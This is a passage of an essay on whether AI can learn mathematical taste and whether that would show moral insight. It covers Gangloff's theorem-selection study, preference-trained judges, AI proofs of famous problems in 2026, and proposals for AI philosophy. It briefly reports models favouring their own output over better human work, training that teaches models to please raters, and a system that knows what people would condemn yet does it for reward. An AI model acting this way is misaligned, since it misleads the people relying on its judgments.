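Gangloff expected mathematicians in different areas to have different tastes, as Gowers's two cultures would suggest. But when he gave each area of Mathlib its own weights, the predictions got slightly worse. One reason is that each area has fewer theorems to learn from, so its weights are noisier. Another possibility is that problem-solvers and theory-builders disagree about something the 15 features don't measure.

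Individual authors have tastes of their own. Gangloff looked at which theorems some 500 prolific mathematicians chose to state in the introductions to their papers. He split each author's papers into two halves and used each half separately to estimate how the author's choices deviated from the general pattern. The two estimates had a correlation of between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. The effect is small, and knowing an author's deviations improved predictions by less than 0.01.

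*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much sharper differences among researchers in quantum computing. After 15 comparisons from each researcher, its system could predict that two people would make opposite choices between the same two proposals. The two findings are compatible. Suppose one proposal scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, and another scores 2 and 5. Someone who cares more about novelty will choose the first, and someone who cares more about generality the second. But both would choose a proposal that scores 5 on both over one that scores 2 on both. Many comparisons between a main theorem and a routine lemma are probably this easy, so people with different priorities can still agree about most of them.

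### Other libraries and newer papers

Agreement inside Mathlib might reflect the habits of the people who write it. Gangloff therefore applied Mathlib's shared weights, without refitting them, to the libraries of two other proof checkers, Metamath and HOL Light, using the only five features that all three libraries share. In Metamath, Mathlib's weights predicted which theorems were on the "100 theorems" list with an AUROC of 0.769, almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.778). In HOL Light, they did better than the library's own weights at predicting which theorems were named after a person (0.749 against 0.715). Mathlib's weights did worse than guessing on Metamath's other named results, which are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law.

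This is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it seems, because Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems is also one of the lists Gangloff used to fit the weights in Mathlib, and largely the same famous theorems appear each time. The test does show that the features still work when the format changes, since the three communities write their proofs differently.

A language model may also do well because it has read that a theorem is famous. Gangloff tested this with 1,418 papers that appeared between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the models he used. The task was to pick out the results that authors had stated in their introductions. The language model scored 0.674 on older papers and 0.702 on the new ones, and the features rose from 0.526 to 0.590. If either had relied on memory, it should have done worse on the new papers. Gangloff thinks the rise comes from the older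 files, which were often incomplete.

Those scores are much lower than the ones for Mathlib. On about 20,000 papers from 2010 to 2018, predictions based on features of the statement alone scored 0.529, hardly better than guessing. Predictions based on features of the proof scored 0.626, and the language model scored 0.669. An ordinary proof doesn't list every result it depends on, so a program can't calculate some of the most useful features. The task is also harder because it compares a paper's main theorem with its other theorems rather than with every small lemma in a library.

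Gangloff calls this agreement evidence only of "intersubjectivity", because the people who select theorems have had similar educations and learned the same canon. He considers shared interest more objective the further it extends, to other libraries, other fields and later judges. But he accepts that his method can't establish full objectivity, since he can test only humans who do mathematics today. A library from a tradition as separate as *wasan* would be a far better test than HOL Light.

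### Close variants and new definitions

A system that explores mathematics has to choose between versions of the same theorem. For example, it could prove that there are infinitely many primes, that there are at least a hundred primes, or that there are infinitely many odd primes. All three are true, but the first is clearly the one to keep.

Gangloff had a language model write variants like these for 1,467 selected theorems, and kept only the variants that a prover could prove. The features ranked the real theorem above all its variants in 33% of cases, compared with 34% for the language model and 21% for guessing. The figure for the features was 55% when they included a measure of how well a statement followed the text before it in the file, but somebody had written that text to lead up to the real theorem, so it revealed the answer.

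Even the 33% may not reflect taste. When Gangloff fitted the weights without any special cases and then tested them on special cases, they ranked the variant above the real theorem 84% of the time. The weights apparently reflected how the language model tends to write each kind of variant rather than what makes a theorem the right one to state.

New definitions are even harder to judge than theorems. In identifying the 2,735 definitions that Mathlib's files list as their main ones, features of the definition reached an AUROC of 0.609, the language model 0.549, and weights carried over from theorems 0.522. Later use of the definition in other results was a better predictor, at 0.677, but no feature of a definition's form helped to predict that use. The Legendre symbol, for example, looked like a trick until Artin's law gave it a wider role. A system that can rank finished theorems may still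 be bad at inventing the concepts needed for future ones.

### Training a judge on preferences

Gangloff didn't train his language model to judge theorems. Developers often do train such judges, usually by showing them pairs of items and telling them which one people preferred. The standard method gives each item a score and uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out in full. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

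chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose a judge scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The predicted chance that people prefer A is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.8)), or about 69%. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the chance the judge gave the actual choice. If people chose A, the penalty is 0.37, and if they chose B, it is 1.17. Training adjusts the judge to minimize the total penalty over many pairs, so surprising choices change it most.

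Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would still give 69%. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading such a score as an absolute measure of worth. The formula also assumes a single number can capture everything people care about. If a mathematician preferred A to B for its elegance, B to C for its usefulness and C to A for its depth, no set of scores could fit all three choices.

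Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers, 32,182 of them in mathematics, using citations instead of human raters. The two papers in each pair came from the same subfield and had similar dates, but their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count.

Their judge is a language model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B, without using the Bradley–Terry formula. It earns a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat reasoning that scored better than its other attempts at the same pair.

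The larger model was evidently quite good at this task before being trained for it, scoring 79.9% on mathematics papers. Training raised its accuracy to 89.7%. The scoring is strict, since an answer counts only if the model picks the correct paper in both orders, so tossing a coin each time would score 25%. But the test pairs were easier than the training pairs, with gaps of at least 32 citations. On mathematics papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.5%.

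A model could predict citations without having taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) objects that citation counts reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than the quality of research. Tong and colleagues tried to control for this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic, and training still helped. That makes prestige a less likely explanation, though a fashionable topic can attract citations whoever writes about it.

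Timing is a bigger problem in mathematics. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it is expected to ever receive, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, less than 19 months after the oldest appeared. They acknowledge that some important papers take a long time to attract citations. Grassmann's work, for example, was still largely ignored in the 1850s, so a judge trained this way at the time would have learned to pass over it.

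They also used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model that proposes research ideas. Other language models preferred its ideas to the untrained model's about 80% of the time, but nobody carried out the research. If all these models overrate ideas that merely sound important, this test would not reveal it.

### What better judgment than the community's would look like

Most of these systems are scored on how well they agree with people, so one that correctly rated a neglected theorem as important would lose marks. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether language models anticipate the research a community goes on to do, states that a high score shows agreement, not merit. It also had experts compare proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts judged AI proposals that didn't match the community's later work to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers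 that also didn't match it. The models' departures from the community therefore looked more like mistakes than insights, though the experts judging them belonged to that community.

A system trained to imitate people can do better than any one of them. Suppose that one of two theorems is better, and that each of 101 referees has a 60% chance of picking it. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, and so will a system that has learned to predict the majority. But predicting the majority only removes mistakes that differ from person to person. If most of the referees had learned to despise combinatorics, the system would learn to rate it low too.

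To find out whether a system could correct a mistake that experts share, we would have to study cases where it disagrees with them. Researchers could collect 200 pairs of new ideas in which the system prefers one and a panel of experts prefers the other. They would record both choices and ask people in other fields to list problems they already wanted to solve. They would then put the same amount of work into each idea, and a proof checker could confirm which ideas helped to solve the listed problems.

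If the system were no better than the experts, its choices should win about 100 of the 200 comparisons, leaving out ties. It would win 120 or more by luck only about three times in a thousand. Winning that many would be good evidence that the system had noticed something the experts had missed. However, the result would only concern usefulness, and the people who supplied the problems would have chosen them by their own taste.

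Until recently such an experiment would have been impractical, because mathematicians won't spend years on ideas they consider worthless just to provide a fair comparison. AI systems that write proofs could do much of that work, using the same amount of computation for each idea. New definitions would be a good place to start, since current systems are poor at predicting which ones people will use.

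## Does getting better at proving theorems bring better taste?

In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but language models were still bad at telling which definitions mathematicians would value. If finding proofs and choosing good questions take the same skill, AI taste should soon catch up. If not, a system could solve every problem people gave it and still be no help in deciding which problems to set.

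### What AI proved, and who chose the problems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and Hilbert and the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on their lists of problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the problem had interested Alpöge since he was a student. By his account, he started the search in an easier setting, then moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument.

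Three days later, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which quantities are hard to calculate. For a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each quantity combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size.

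In August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten other major problems. One was a version of Ramsey's party problem in which every pair of guests gets one of *k* colours, and the goal is to find how many guests are needed to guarantee that some three of them have all their pairs in the same colour. OpenAI's model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) says he hadn't necessarily expected anyone to prove this in his lifetime.

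People had posed all these problems long before an AI system attempted them. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, found that a single prompt was sometimes enough to solve a difficult one. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) gives the general form of the prompt as "Solve problem X, perhaps building on Y and Z", followed by instructions to persist and to check the results. The person who writes the prompt still supplies X, and sometimes Y and Z.

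### Why a prover might need taste

Some mathematicians used to expect that computers would become good at proving statements but would need people to tell them what to prove. Gowers argued against this in his 2022 lecture *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?* In his Fields Institute abstract, he wrote that a program unable to distinguish interesting statements from boring ones "will be extremely limited in what it can prove".

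The reason is that a long proof needs intermediate results, and there are too many candidates to try them all. Suppose a proof needs a chain of 12 lemmas, and each stage offers ten candidates, only one of which leads to a proof. A program that tries everything has 10¹², or a trillion, chains to check. If it can rule out eight of the ten candidates at each stage without discarding the right one, it has only 2¹², or 4,096.

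Computing power is a poor substitute for this kind of judgment. With a thousand times as many attempts, the program that tries everything can build a chain only three lemmas longer. The more selective program can add ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real searches are messier, but a prover that couldn't tell which lemmas were promising would get stuck very early.

Balázs starts from a similar premise but reaches a different conclusion about AI. In an essay he submitted in September 2026, he asks whether enormous knowledge and computing power can beat human intuition for beauty in every area of mathematics. He leaves the question open but leans towards no, at least for many years, because he thinks language models are very far from a useful sense of beauty, and it is hard to search efficiently without one. The November proofs make this position harder to hold, because either the models had more taste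 than Balázs thought or finding proofs takes less taste than he and Gowers assumed.

### Speed in place of judgment

By August, Gowers himself had some evidence that it takes less. He noticed that most of the famous problems language models had solved required an example or a counterexample. He suggested that the models benefit from knowing a great many standard arguments and from being fast enough to make many failed attempts. If so, they would do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none of them especially novel, until one works. People would be better, for the moment, at digging into a problem until they find a conceptual argument. Experts' reactions gave him some support, since they were often amazed at first and then realised that a suitable specialist could have found the argument quite easily with a small hint.

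The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which OpenAI published in September, fits this description. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for one agent working without a break.

But trying ordinary ideas also takes selection, because there are endless ways to combine them. Gowers's research group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers accepts that language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. Nobody had to program taste into these models, but they could have absorbed some from the mathematics they were trained on. A commenter on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* suggested in 2022 that a system familiar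 with everything that had proved useful in the past might develop superhuman taste. Gangloff found that a language model can pick out many of the theorems mathematicians select, which also suggests that it has acquired some of their taste.

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) points out that no AI system had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be an exception, but nobody can easily tell, because it consists of 17 million lines of Lean and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, quotes his description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Formal proofs contain a lot of routine detail, so we can learn little about the ideas from the length of the code. But the failed readable version suggests that the ability to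 find a proof was well ahead of the ability to explain it.

### Choosing lemmas and choosing goals

Gowers's argument is strongest for lemmas. A lemma is good for a particular proof if it helps to finish that proof, and a proof checker can confirm that it did. A system that makes millions of attempts therefore gets plenty of feedback on which lemmas to try, but no such feedback on whether the theorem was worth proving.

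The two kinds of choice can also favour different statements. If a proof needs only a hundred primes, a reward just for finishing the proof does not favour Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes over the weaker statement that there are at least a hundred. A mathematician would keep Euclid's theorem because it is simpler and other people can use it.

Even so, the line between lemmas and goals is not sharp. In another comment on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, the mathematician Will Sawin observed that small tasks in mathematics resemble large ones. Making sense of one sentence in a paper can take the same cycle of guessing, testing and reformulating as a decades-long research programme. A theorem can also be a goal for one person and a lemma for another, as Szemerédi's regularity lemma was. So a system that became good at choosing lemmas for very large projects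 would probably choose many theorems that mathematicians value, though somebody would still have to decide what those projects were for.

In people, practice at proving things seems to improve taste. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which are themselves 6 apart. He found that repeating this process with *n*th powers always leads to a row in which every entry is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but having discovered it himself later helped him understand the subject much better.

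A training process that rewarded only complete proofs would have given him nothing for that work. AI systems may pick up something similar, but their rewards don't require it. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If he is right, mathematicians who leave the proofs to AI may start to ask worse questions.

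### Who decides what matters?

In 2021 the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh imagined a program, Alephzero, that teaches itself school and college mathematics, works through every exercise in a well-known series of graduate textbooks, and is available for mathematicians everywhere to download the next morning. In his essay he asks what would happen over the following decade, and he spends much of it on what makes a statement interesting and how that might change. According to Gowers's abstract, he and Venkatesh both think that how interesting a statement is relates to objective features of how it fits into the rest of mathematics. If they are right, a computer could learn to recognise interesting statements.

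Venkatesh was more cautious once such programs existed. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he warns that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding. Even a program with perfect taste could leave people fewer chances to understand mathematics for themselves.

In a declaration published in September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists explain why solved problems used to be a reasonable proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. Students likewise learned to ask new questions during the years they spent getting answers. The medallists fear that AI will supply answers without bringing this understanding or teaching people to ask new questions.

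Gowers agreed with much of this but didn't sign. He still thinks mathematics benefits from both problem-solvers and theory-builders, and he didn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament was wrong. In his reply in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen points out that no individual can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages by many people. A "village of mathematicians" may likewise have to work together to interpret AI proofs.

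Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, wants mathematicians to decide what they want from their subject instead of predicting what will happen to it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he argues that the significance of most theorems comes from the value people assign to them. Mathematicians could once judge significance largely by whether a result advanced an established goal or overcame a notorious obstacle. Now that machines can do the technical work, he thinks mathematicians must openly choose what to reward, and that "moving the goalposts" is part of their job. AI can help them explore and evaluate questions, but it cannot decide what matters to them.

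On this view, AI could never have better taste than people in choosing ultimate goals, because human choices set the standard. That is plausible for some decisions, such as how much a department should value the joy of solving problems, but less plausible for significance in general. Braverman compares proofs to gold, whose price would collapse if somebody learned to make it cheaply. But gold would still conduct electricity just as well, and a theorem's connections to other fields don't depend on how much work it took to find them. Poincaré was wrong that nothing more would come of curves without slopes, regardless of what mathematicians of his day valued. A machine could be better than people at predicting what an idea will lead to, while people still decided which outcomes they wanted.

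In a statement quoted by Tao (2026) in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect mathematicians to go on formulating and ranking questions, but concede that AI may eventually become better at this too.

### Judgment in real research work

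Some of the best evidence on whether stronger models have better research judgment comes from outside pure mathematics. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

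A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a system that has to decide which of its own theorems to keep.

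The scores also suggest that this kind of judgment doesn't simply follow from general ability. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. But 82% is much higher than the best score a month earlier, so the weaknesses may not last. Writing a good report on AI also takes different knowledge from choosing a good problem in number theory.

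It is hard to find cases where experts praised an AI system's choice of question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, asked Claude Fable 5.2 for original academic research, and calls the result "actually interesting and useful". That is encouraging, but research can be useful even if its question isn't especially good. In mathematics, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini thought a theorem that AI models had suggested to them was worth publishing, but it contributed to work on combinatorial invariance, a subject people had already chosen.

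### When listed problems become cheap to solve

Most of the AI successes of 2026 were on problems that people had already singled out. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) uses the term "checklist model" for the idea that mathematics advances by working through such problems. She contrasts it with a view of progress as open-ended, in which people keep renegotiating what mathematics is for.

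A list of open problems can measure significance because experts chose problems they thought mattered, and because a problem that had resisted everyone would probably need a new method. If proofs become much easier to produce, the experts' opinion still counts, but a solution is much weaker evidence of a new method. Suppose mathematicians solve ten problems from a list in a decade, and eight of the solutions introduce new methods. If AI systems then solve another 90 with standard techniques, the number of solutions with new methods is still eight, but their share falls from 80% to 8%.

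Problems that survive a serious attempt by AI might then attract more interest, since standard techniques have evidently failed. They would still need to be important for some other reason, because a pointless problem can also be hard. There may also be fewer good problems to list. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that people are mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians have a reason to keep promising questions to themselves.

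STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may now submit at most five papers. The conference makes all submissions public under the authors' names and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

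The videos test whether authors understand their results, not whether the results matter. The limit on submissions has more to do with taste, because someone with twenty correct theorems must decide which five deserve other people's time. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to be stricter still. The group suggests that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them. A committee could learn something about a candidate's taste from the three works chosen, as long as the candidate didn't have a language model choose them.

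## Would AI taste in mathematics be better evidence of moral insight than AI proofs?

A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis can evidently find truths that people had missed. It is natural to hope that a later system could do the same in ethics and notice, for example, an injustice that almost everyone now accepts. But proof checkers helped to train the systems that prove theorems, and ethics has nothing like them. Mathematical taste may be a better comparison, because people have to exercise it without a checker too. The argument runs as follows:

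1. AI systems became good at proving theorems largely because a proof checker could confirm which attempts had worked.
2. No agreed procedure can confirm a moral judgment.
3. No agreed procedure can confirm a judgment of mathematical taste either.
4. Success in one subject is better evidence about another if a system would have to learn both under similar conditions.
5. So AI success at mathematical taste would be better evidence of possible moral insight than AI success at proofs.

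Klowden and Tao support the claims about mathematics, since they say its softer parts are harder to verify and so harder to train AI on. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, says the answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. The philosopher Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, says much the same about ethics. Step 4 is a reconstruction of what the argument needs, and none of these writers draws the argument's conclusion.

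Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* how well AI can do when something like a checker is available. They set AI agents to work on ten faults of language models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents. Human taste was apparently of little use to a system that could test its ideas against a score, which moral questions don't provide.

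Step 1 needs the word "largely", because language models also learned from mathematics that people wrote, and Gowers was right that a prover has to choose among an enormous number of possible lemmas. Success at proving theorems is therefore some evidence of judgment.

### Three kinds of success

How much better the evidence from taste would be depends on whether the system only agrees with experts or disagrees with them and turns out to be right.

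Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI systems are discerning, meaning that they can recognise truths about value that go beyond human opinion. Suppose also that 95% of the discerning systems can prove hard theorems, and so can 90% of the others. Then 910 systems can prove hard theorems, of which 190 are discerning and 720 are not. Learning that a system can prove hard theorems therefore raises the chance that it is discerning from 20% to only 21% (190/910).

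| Kind of success | Discerning systems that succeed (of 200) | Other systems that succeed (of 800) | Chance that a successful system is discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves hard theorems | 190 (95%) | 720 (90%) | 21% |
| Matches experts' taste | 180 (90%) | 600 (75%) | 23% |
| Departs from experts and proves right later | 100 (50%) | 80 (10%) | 56% |

Matching experts' taste is hardly better evidence of moral insight than proving theorems, because a system can learn what experts like from what they write. A language model with no training for the task could already pick out many of the theorems that mathematicians select. So if "success at taste" means agreement with experts, the argument's conclusion is true but matters little.

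The chance that a system is discerning is much higher after a vindicated departure, because a discerning system is five times as likely as the others to achieve one. But this result is also the most sensitive to the assumed numbers. If 30% of the other systems could achieve a vindicated departure, perhaps by spotting patterns in which ideas tend to catch on, the chance would fall from 56% to 29%. If 40% could, it would be 24%. Someone who starts with only a 5% chance that a system is discerning would reach 21% after a vindicated departure, but would stay at about 5% after proof success. If imitating experts were much harder than it seems, so that only 30% of the other systems could do it, matching experts would raise the chance from 20% to 43%.

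If a system attempted the hardest test and failed, that would also be evidence about whether it is discerning. With the numbers in the table, the probability that it is would fall from 20% to 12%.

All this concerns truths about value in general, and a system with good taste in mathematics might still be hopeless at ethics. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of systems with vindicated taste in mathematics also have moral insight, compared with 5% of the rest, and that the percentages in the table apply only to mathematics. Most of the disagreement about the argument is over the 30% figure. On these assumptions, the chance that a system has moral insight is 10% before the test. It stays at 10% if the system succeeds at proofs, reaches 11% if it matches experts' taste, and rises to 19% if it disagrees with them and turns out to be right.

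### Where taste and morality differ

Mathematical taste can be checked, though slowly, because later use can vindicate a judgment of significance. A critic could argue that being testable in this way makes significance unlike morality. The critic could add that elegance is more like morality, but that a test of it can show only whether a system agrees with people.

The best answer is that we need a way to check the system's judgments when we test it, but not when we train it. Suppose a system learns only from mathematics written before 2027 and singles out a neglected definition that other fields begin to need in 2035. Nobody could have rewarded it for that choice during training, so it must have judged well without feedback on that case, and the later uses only let us find out that it did.

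This answer is incomplete, because any system trained on the history of mathematics has data on which older ideas lasted. Tong and colleagues went further and trained their judge directly on citation counts. A system can learn from thousands of such outcomes what fruitful ideas tend to look like. It can also learn from history which moral reforms won, but that is different from learning which were right.

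Another objection assumes that depth is response-dependent, meaning that a theorem is deep because of how trained mathematicians respond to it. On this view, an AI that learns to recognise depth has learned about mathematicians. It has not shown that it can find truths that are independent of people, which is what a robust moral realist wants to know. Bentham's Bulldog replies to the corresponding worry about ethics that if moral truths depend on what we would value under certain conditions, AI should find them more easily, because what people would value is an ordinary factual question. That seems right in principle, but nobody can put humanity into ideal conditions to see what we would value. They also argue that the dependence of moral truth on our attitudes is itself unverifiable, so anyone who claims to know it must accept that people can know unverifiable things. This works against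 someone who is certain of the response-dependent view, but not against someone who only finds it likely.

Moral judgments also apply to people regardless of their preferences. A student who finds number theory dull can study geometry without wronging anybody, but someone who thinks slavery is wrong thinks that slave owners must stop, whatever they prefer. An AI could be superb at choosing theorems without showing that it grasps such a requirement. One can reply that the judgments differ in what they are about but may still draw on overlapping skills, as the similarity between Bentham's principle about disgust and a deep theorem suggests.

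Despite the overlap, mathematical and moral judgment differ in practice. A mathematics department can hire both a problem-solver and a theory-builder and let each work in their own way, but a country has to either permit slavery or forbid it. A student might reasonably follow an AI's advice about a thesis problem if it was right 60% of the time, though nobody should rewrite the criminal law on advice that was right only that often.

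Another problem is that developers often train language models on people's ratings, which can teach a model to please the raters. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, compares AI doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands, which at the time often had four or six fingers. Anyone can see that a six-fingered hand is wrong, and developers can take more photographs of hands. Good philosophy, however, is scarce in the training data, nobody can produce more of it quickly, and people can't easily tell how well a system is doing it. A commenter adds that training on human ratings favours philosophy that merely looks good, and sees this as one case of a general problem with such training.

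A system trained to please mathematicians might likewise learn which theorems sound impressive. But that would not help it pick out an idea that experts dismiss and later need. This is another reason to care about cases where a system disagrees with experts and is later proved right. In ethics, a system that disagreed with its raters would lose reward whether it was right or wrong, and no later discovery would prove it right.

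People also have stronger motives to deceive themselves about morality than about mathematics. A planter who admitted that slavery was wrong stood to lose a fortune, whereas a topologist who admits that combinatorics is important loses little. Writing about ethics therefore probably contains more self-serving argument than writing about mathematics, and language models learn from both. An AI doesn't have the planter's financial stake, and Bentham's Bulldog expects very capable systems to avoid some common human errors, such as neglecting the size of a problem because we can't picture it. If so, AI may have more human error to correct in ethics than in mathematics. But a model can absorb a prejudice from its training text without sharing the motive behind it, and the companies that train models have interests of their own.

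Together these objections make 30% look generous. The one about rewards seems to me the most damaging for systems trained by current methods, because it implies that ordinary training would tend to remove any moral insight a system had.

### Choosing methods where answers can be checked

Other writers have looked for ways to get good philosophy out of AI without relying on mathematical taste. Bentham's Bulldog, writing as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, puts the chance at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI didn't reach those answers, they think it would probably get closer than people do.

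Part of their case is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection never favored people for solving philosophical problems, yet it produced people who know some philosophy, and AI developers can aim at philosophical skill directly. Street would dispute the analogy for ethics, since she thinks selection gave us moral beliefs that were useful whether or not they were true.

The post also lists things we know without being able to verify them, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the observable universe. A commenter on the Forethought site replies that we believe this because well-tested physics implies it. The commenter thinks moral knowledge comes from experience too, which is close to Anderson's view of social experiments. But no moral theory has passed tests like those of physics, so the star example is of little help in ethics.

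The plan that Bentham's Bulldog finds most promising comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed how AI could extend expert advice to subjects that people now leave to subjective judgment, including philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several extremely capable systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to simple general principles. The developers would see which constitution did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where they could check the answers. They would then ask the system with that constitution questions whose answers they could not check.

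This would weed out some bad habits of reasoning, such as ignoring evidence or trusting every coincidence. But it can't distinguish between two systems that differ only in their moral starting points. If one begins with the intuition that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's, and the other with the intuition that it hardly matters, they could still predict every eclipse equally well. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics may require the right initial intuitions, but thinks the plan comes about as close as we can get.

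One commenter thinks we can do better by also asking whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog partly agrees and suggests adding questions whose answers we can't verify but are confident we know. The danger is that we may be confident and wrong. English judges of 1785 would have been confident that sodomy deserved punishment, and would have rejected any system that agreed with Bentham that it didn't.

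Judgments of mathematical significance would be a useful addition to Shulman's tests. Unlike eclipse predictions, they depend on a system's sense of what is worth having. They can also eventually be checked without assuming that today's experts are right.

### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason. Developers would use the grades to train systems that reason somewhat better than the philosophers, those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would try to reward skill rather than agreement with their own conclusions.

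The ladder works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Most of us can tell that Derek Parfit was a better philosopher than we are, so this is plausible for the lowest rungs, but a commenter asks why we should believe it in general. A proof checker guarantees that better work can be recognised when the work is a proof, but we have less reason to be confident about judgments of worth. A grader that preferred its own output to better work, as the models in Epoch AI's tests did, would prevent further improvement.

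Small errors could also compound. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that each generation of graders preserved 95% of what made the previous standard good. Only about 60% would be left after ten generations (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and no outside check would reveal this drift.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers they converge on. Convergence would be stronger evidence if the ladders started from different places, but most language models learn from much the same text. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the ladders might never converge, since the best possible Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the best possible utilitarian.

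### Philosophy as something humans do

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, doubts that ethics has one correct method for AI to discover. He sees philosophy largely as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, most people have a rough idea of what morality requires but may not know whether it permits medical experiments on pigs. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our practices to that case, but we may still care a great deal that an AI extends them in our way. Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. Teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

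He separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects very advanced systems to acquire the ability eventually, and worries more about whether they will use it. This limits what any test of taste could show, because a system could correctly identify which theorems are deep and still work on whatever earns a reward. It could also predict what people would condemn on reflection and still do it.

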